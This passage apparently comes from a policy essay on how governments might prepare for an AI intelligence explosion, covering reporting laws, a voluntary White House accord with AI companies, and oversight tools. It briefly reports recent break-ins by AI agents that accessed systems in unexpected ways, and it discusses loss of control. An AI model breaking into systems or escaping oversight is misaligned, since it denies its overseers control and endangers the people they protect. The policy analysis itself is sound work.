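- The country should invest in AI safety, share AI's benefits and prepare society for disruption.
- It should learn to see what the best AI systems can do at home and abroad, and how to verify an international agreement.
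- It should rebuild its national security institutions for an age of advanced AI.
- It should help citizens, companies and officials respond, with better information and with "break-glass plans" for a crisis.

The strategy sets out seven broad policies that a future president might want. They range from racing ahead and relying on markets for safety, through developing superintelligence jointly with China, to a verified worldwide halt. In the most desperate one, Americans build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive. The best choice depends on five uncertainties:

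| What nobody yet knows | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for going faster is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using it is more attractive | Restrain it, or protect people in other ways |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperative policies become possible | Only coercion could hold AI back |
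| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
| Can a government suppress a rival's programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press on regardless |

An intelligence explosion would affect the answers to most of these questions, though none of them is about whether one will happen. If the leader's pace rose tenfold before the rival's did, a rival that is one year behind today might fall behind by the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace. That would make a decisive lead much more plausible.

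Keeping options open suits deep uncertainty, but it has drawbacks. Some options expire. For example, a country can't negotiate limits on automated research after its rival has finished automating. Preserving one option can also weaken another. If the United States visibly prepares to sabotage foreign programmes, China has less reason to trust it in a joint one. A government can also keep its options open indefinitely to avoid deciding. Triggers help here too, because they commit the government to using an option once set conditions are met.

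Clark thinks current American policy is mostly the "acceleration" option, and compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. The comparison is fair, though Clark's company is one of those building AI.

On the invented figures, all four decision rules would support the reporting rule, though they disagree about a halt. The reporting rule passes the expected value test at 0.1%, gives a precautionary official the evidence to demand proof of safety, causes almost no regret if nothing happens, and supplies the measurements that triggers require. Officials can therefore begin with reporting before they settle which decision rule is right.

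### What cannot be left until later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress perhaps a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people into a rapid series of decisions that will be hard to reverse. They disagree with some people who expect superintelligence, who think we only need to make sure beforehand that it does what people intend, because it can then solve everything else.

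They identify two kinds of problem that people can't hand over to future AI. Some arise before AI can help. If AI can help a terrorist design a virus two years before it can protect us from one, people will have to provide the protection in the meantime. Others can only be addressed early. Rules about who may control a superintelligence are useless if the first person to control one has already seized power.

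These two tests can help a ministry with few staff set priorities. Officials could reasonably leave the question of how to tax an economy ten times as large as today's until they have better AI to help them. A stockpile of protective equipment can't wait, because factories will need months to make the equipment however good the AI's advice is.

Chan and colleagues organise their proposals around three priorities, of which visibility is the most urgent. Besides standard reports, they suggest that governments consider independent tests of AI systems before a company uses them internally, or even auditors who work inside the company, as inspectors do in American nuclear power and banking. Officials need this information now because they can't recognise an acceleration without figures from before it began.

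Governments' next priority is being able to **steer and constrain** the process. They could require safety measures before a company continues automated research, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research programs without shutting down everything else. They could also require some automated research to run on isolated networks, and develop ways to check that other countries keep an agreement. Most of these tools would take years to build but could then sit unused, so it makes sense to build them early and use them only when a trigger is met.

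The last is **adaptation**. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control, better medical defences, and AI tools that help parliaments and courts keep a check on governments. Many of these would be useful even if progress stayed at today's pace. Better medical defences, for example, would help hospitals cope with natural viruses as well as engineered ones.

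The paper doesn't estimate what its proposals would cost or how much harm they would avert, so officials can't yet put them into a break-even table. Someone could usefully spend the next six months making those estimates.

### What laws and agreements already require

Governments have begun to regulate the most advanced AI, but mostly as a product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main laws treat AI that a company uses only internally, which is where an intelligence explosion would probably start. Companies often run internal versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and may let them change the company's code or launch training runs.

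| Law | AI used inside the company | Reporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered, but the law doesn't define key terms such as "extensively" | Summaries every quarter, incidents within 15 days | Nobody independently verifies the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, with the same undefined terms | Summaries every quarter, incidents within 72 hours | No independent verification and no protection for whistleblowers |
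| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently covered if a company puts a system into service for its own use | Detailed reports when a model reaches the market, but mainly a general safety framework for internal systems | The company decides which changes are big enough for a new assessment |

Each law has some strengths. California protects certain employees who report dangers, and New York makes developers register, so officials at least know whom to ask. Europe requires companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. That exemption is narrow, but a company might try to claim it for an AI that only does AI research, the case that matters most here.

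The deadlines are based on roughly today's pace of progress. If progress were ten times as fast, a quarterly summary would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, 15 days would cover five months, and even 72 hours would cover a month.

The US government has chosen agreements over laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

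The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now promised. By 31 December, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

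The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor. The controls respond to recent break-ins by AI agents and are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the five promises requires a company to measure how much of its research is done by AI or whether that is speeding up progress. Asking the auditors to measure both once they are inside would add little to the cost of an audit.

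A new body also needs staff. In 2022, the Pentagon assigned an office to oversee responsible military use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That office doesn't deal with intelligence explosions, but a unit that did would need similar specialists, and AI companies can pay them far more.

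### Objections to preparing now

Critics of expected value point out that tiny chances of vast losses can justify almost anything. Suppose a lobbyist claims a one in a billion chance that a phone mast will end civilisation, and values civilisation at $100 million billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so by this reasoning the government should pay up to that much to remove the mast. Another lobbyist could claim an equally tiny chance that removing it will end civilisation, which would justify paying just as much to keep it.

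This is a good objection to arguments that use extinction to make up for a negligible probability. It has less force against preparing for an intelligence explosion, because the chance doesn't appear to be negligible and the cheap measures are worthwhile without a vast loss. The reporting rule breaks even at damage of less than a tenth of a year's world output. A minister can avoid relying on extinction by asking whether a measure would still be worthwhile if nobody died. If it wouldn't, it needs much better evidence about the probability.

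Others object that preparation would divert money that could help people whom AI is harming today. The break-even table leaves this out because it compares each measure only with doing nothing. Suppose the ministry could instead spend the same $0.1 billion on enforcing rules against biased hiring software, with certain benefits worth $1 billion. The reporting rule would then need a chance of at least 1%, ten times as high as before. It would still pass, but the emergency force might fail a similar comparison. Officials should make this comparison openly for every measure, and for scarce staff as well as money.

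The danger that governments will abuse emergency powers is harder to address. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favours. A government could also declare an emergency for political reasons, and secrecy about AI would make this difficult to challenge. A law can reduce the danger by setting public triggers, applying them to every company above the same threshold, letting courts review how the powers are used, and ending those powers automatically after a few months. These safeguards are much easier to agree on before anyone knows which company or party will benefit.

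An intelligence explosion could give a company or a president the means to escape control even if governments do nothing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore want checks inside companies and between countries as well as within governments. A parliament should still refuse to grant the power to halt research if the country's courts are too weak to restrain the people who would use it. Reporting rules and better defences are safer there because they give the government less power to abuse.

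Finally, rules made too early may be wrong. For example, the laws that Kwon and Casper examined are based on an idea from product regulation, that a company first develops a system and then releases it. But a company that changes its internal AI every day never reaches a clear moment of release. Thresholds also go out of date. If a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and efficiency improves about sixfold a year, a company can train an equally capable model a year later with a sixth of that amount and escape the law.

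Rules about information usually stay useful longer than rules about technology, because a mistaken reporting form is easier to replace than a mistaken ban. Lawmakers can also let an agency update the thresholds and set the law to expire unless they renew it. But if progress became ten times as fast, even a one-year law would span ten years of progress at today's rate.
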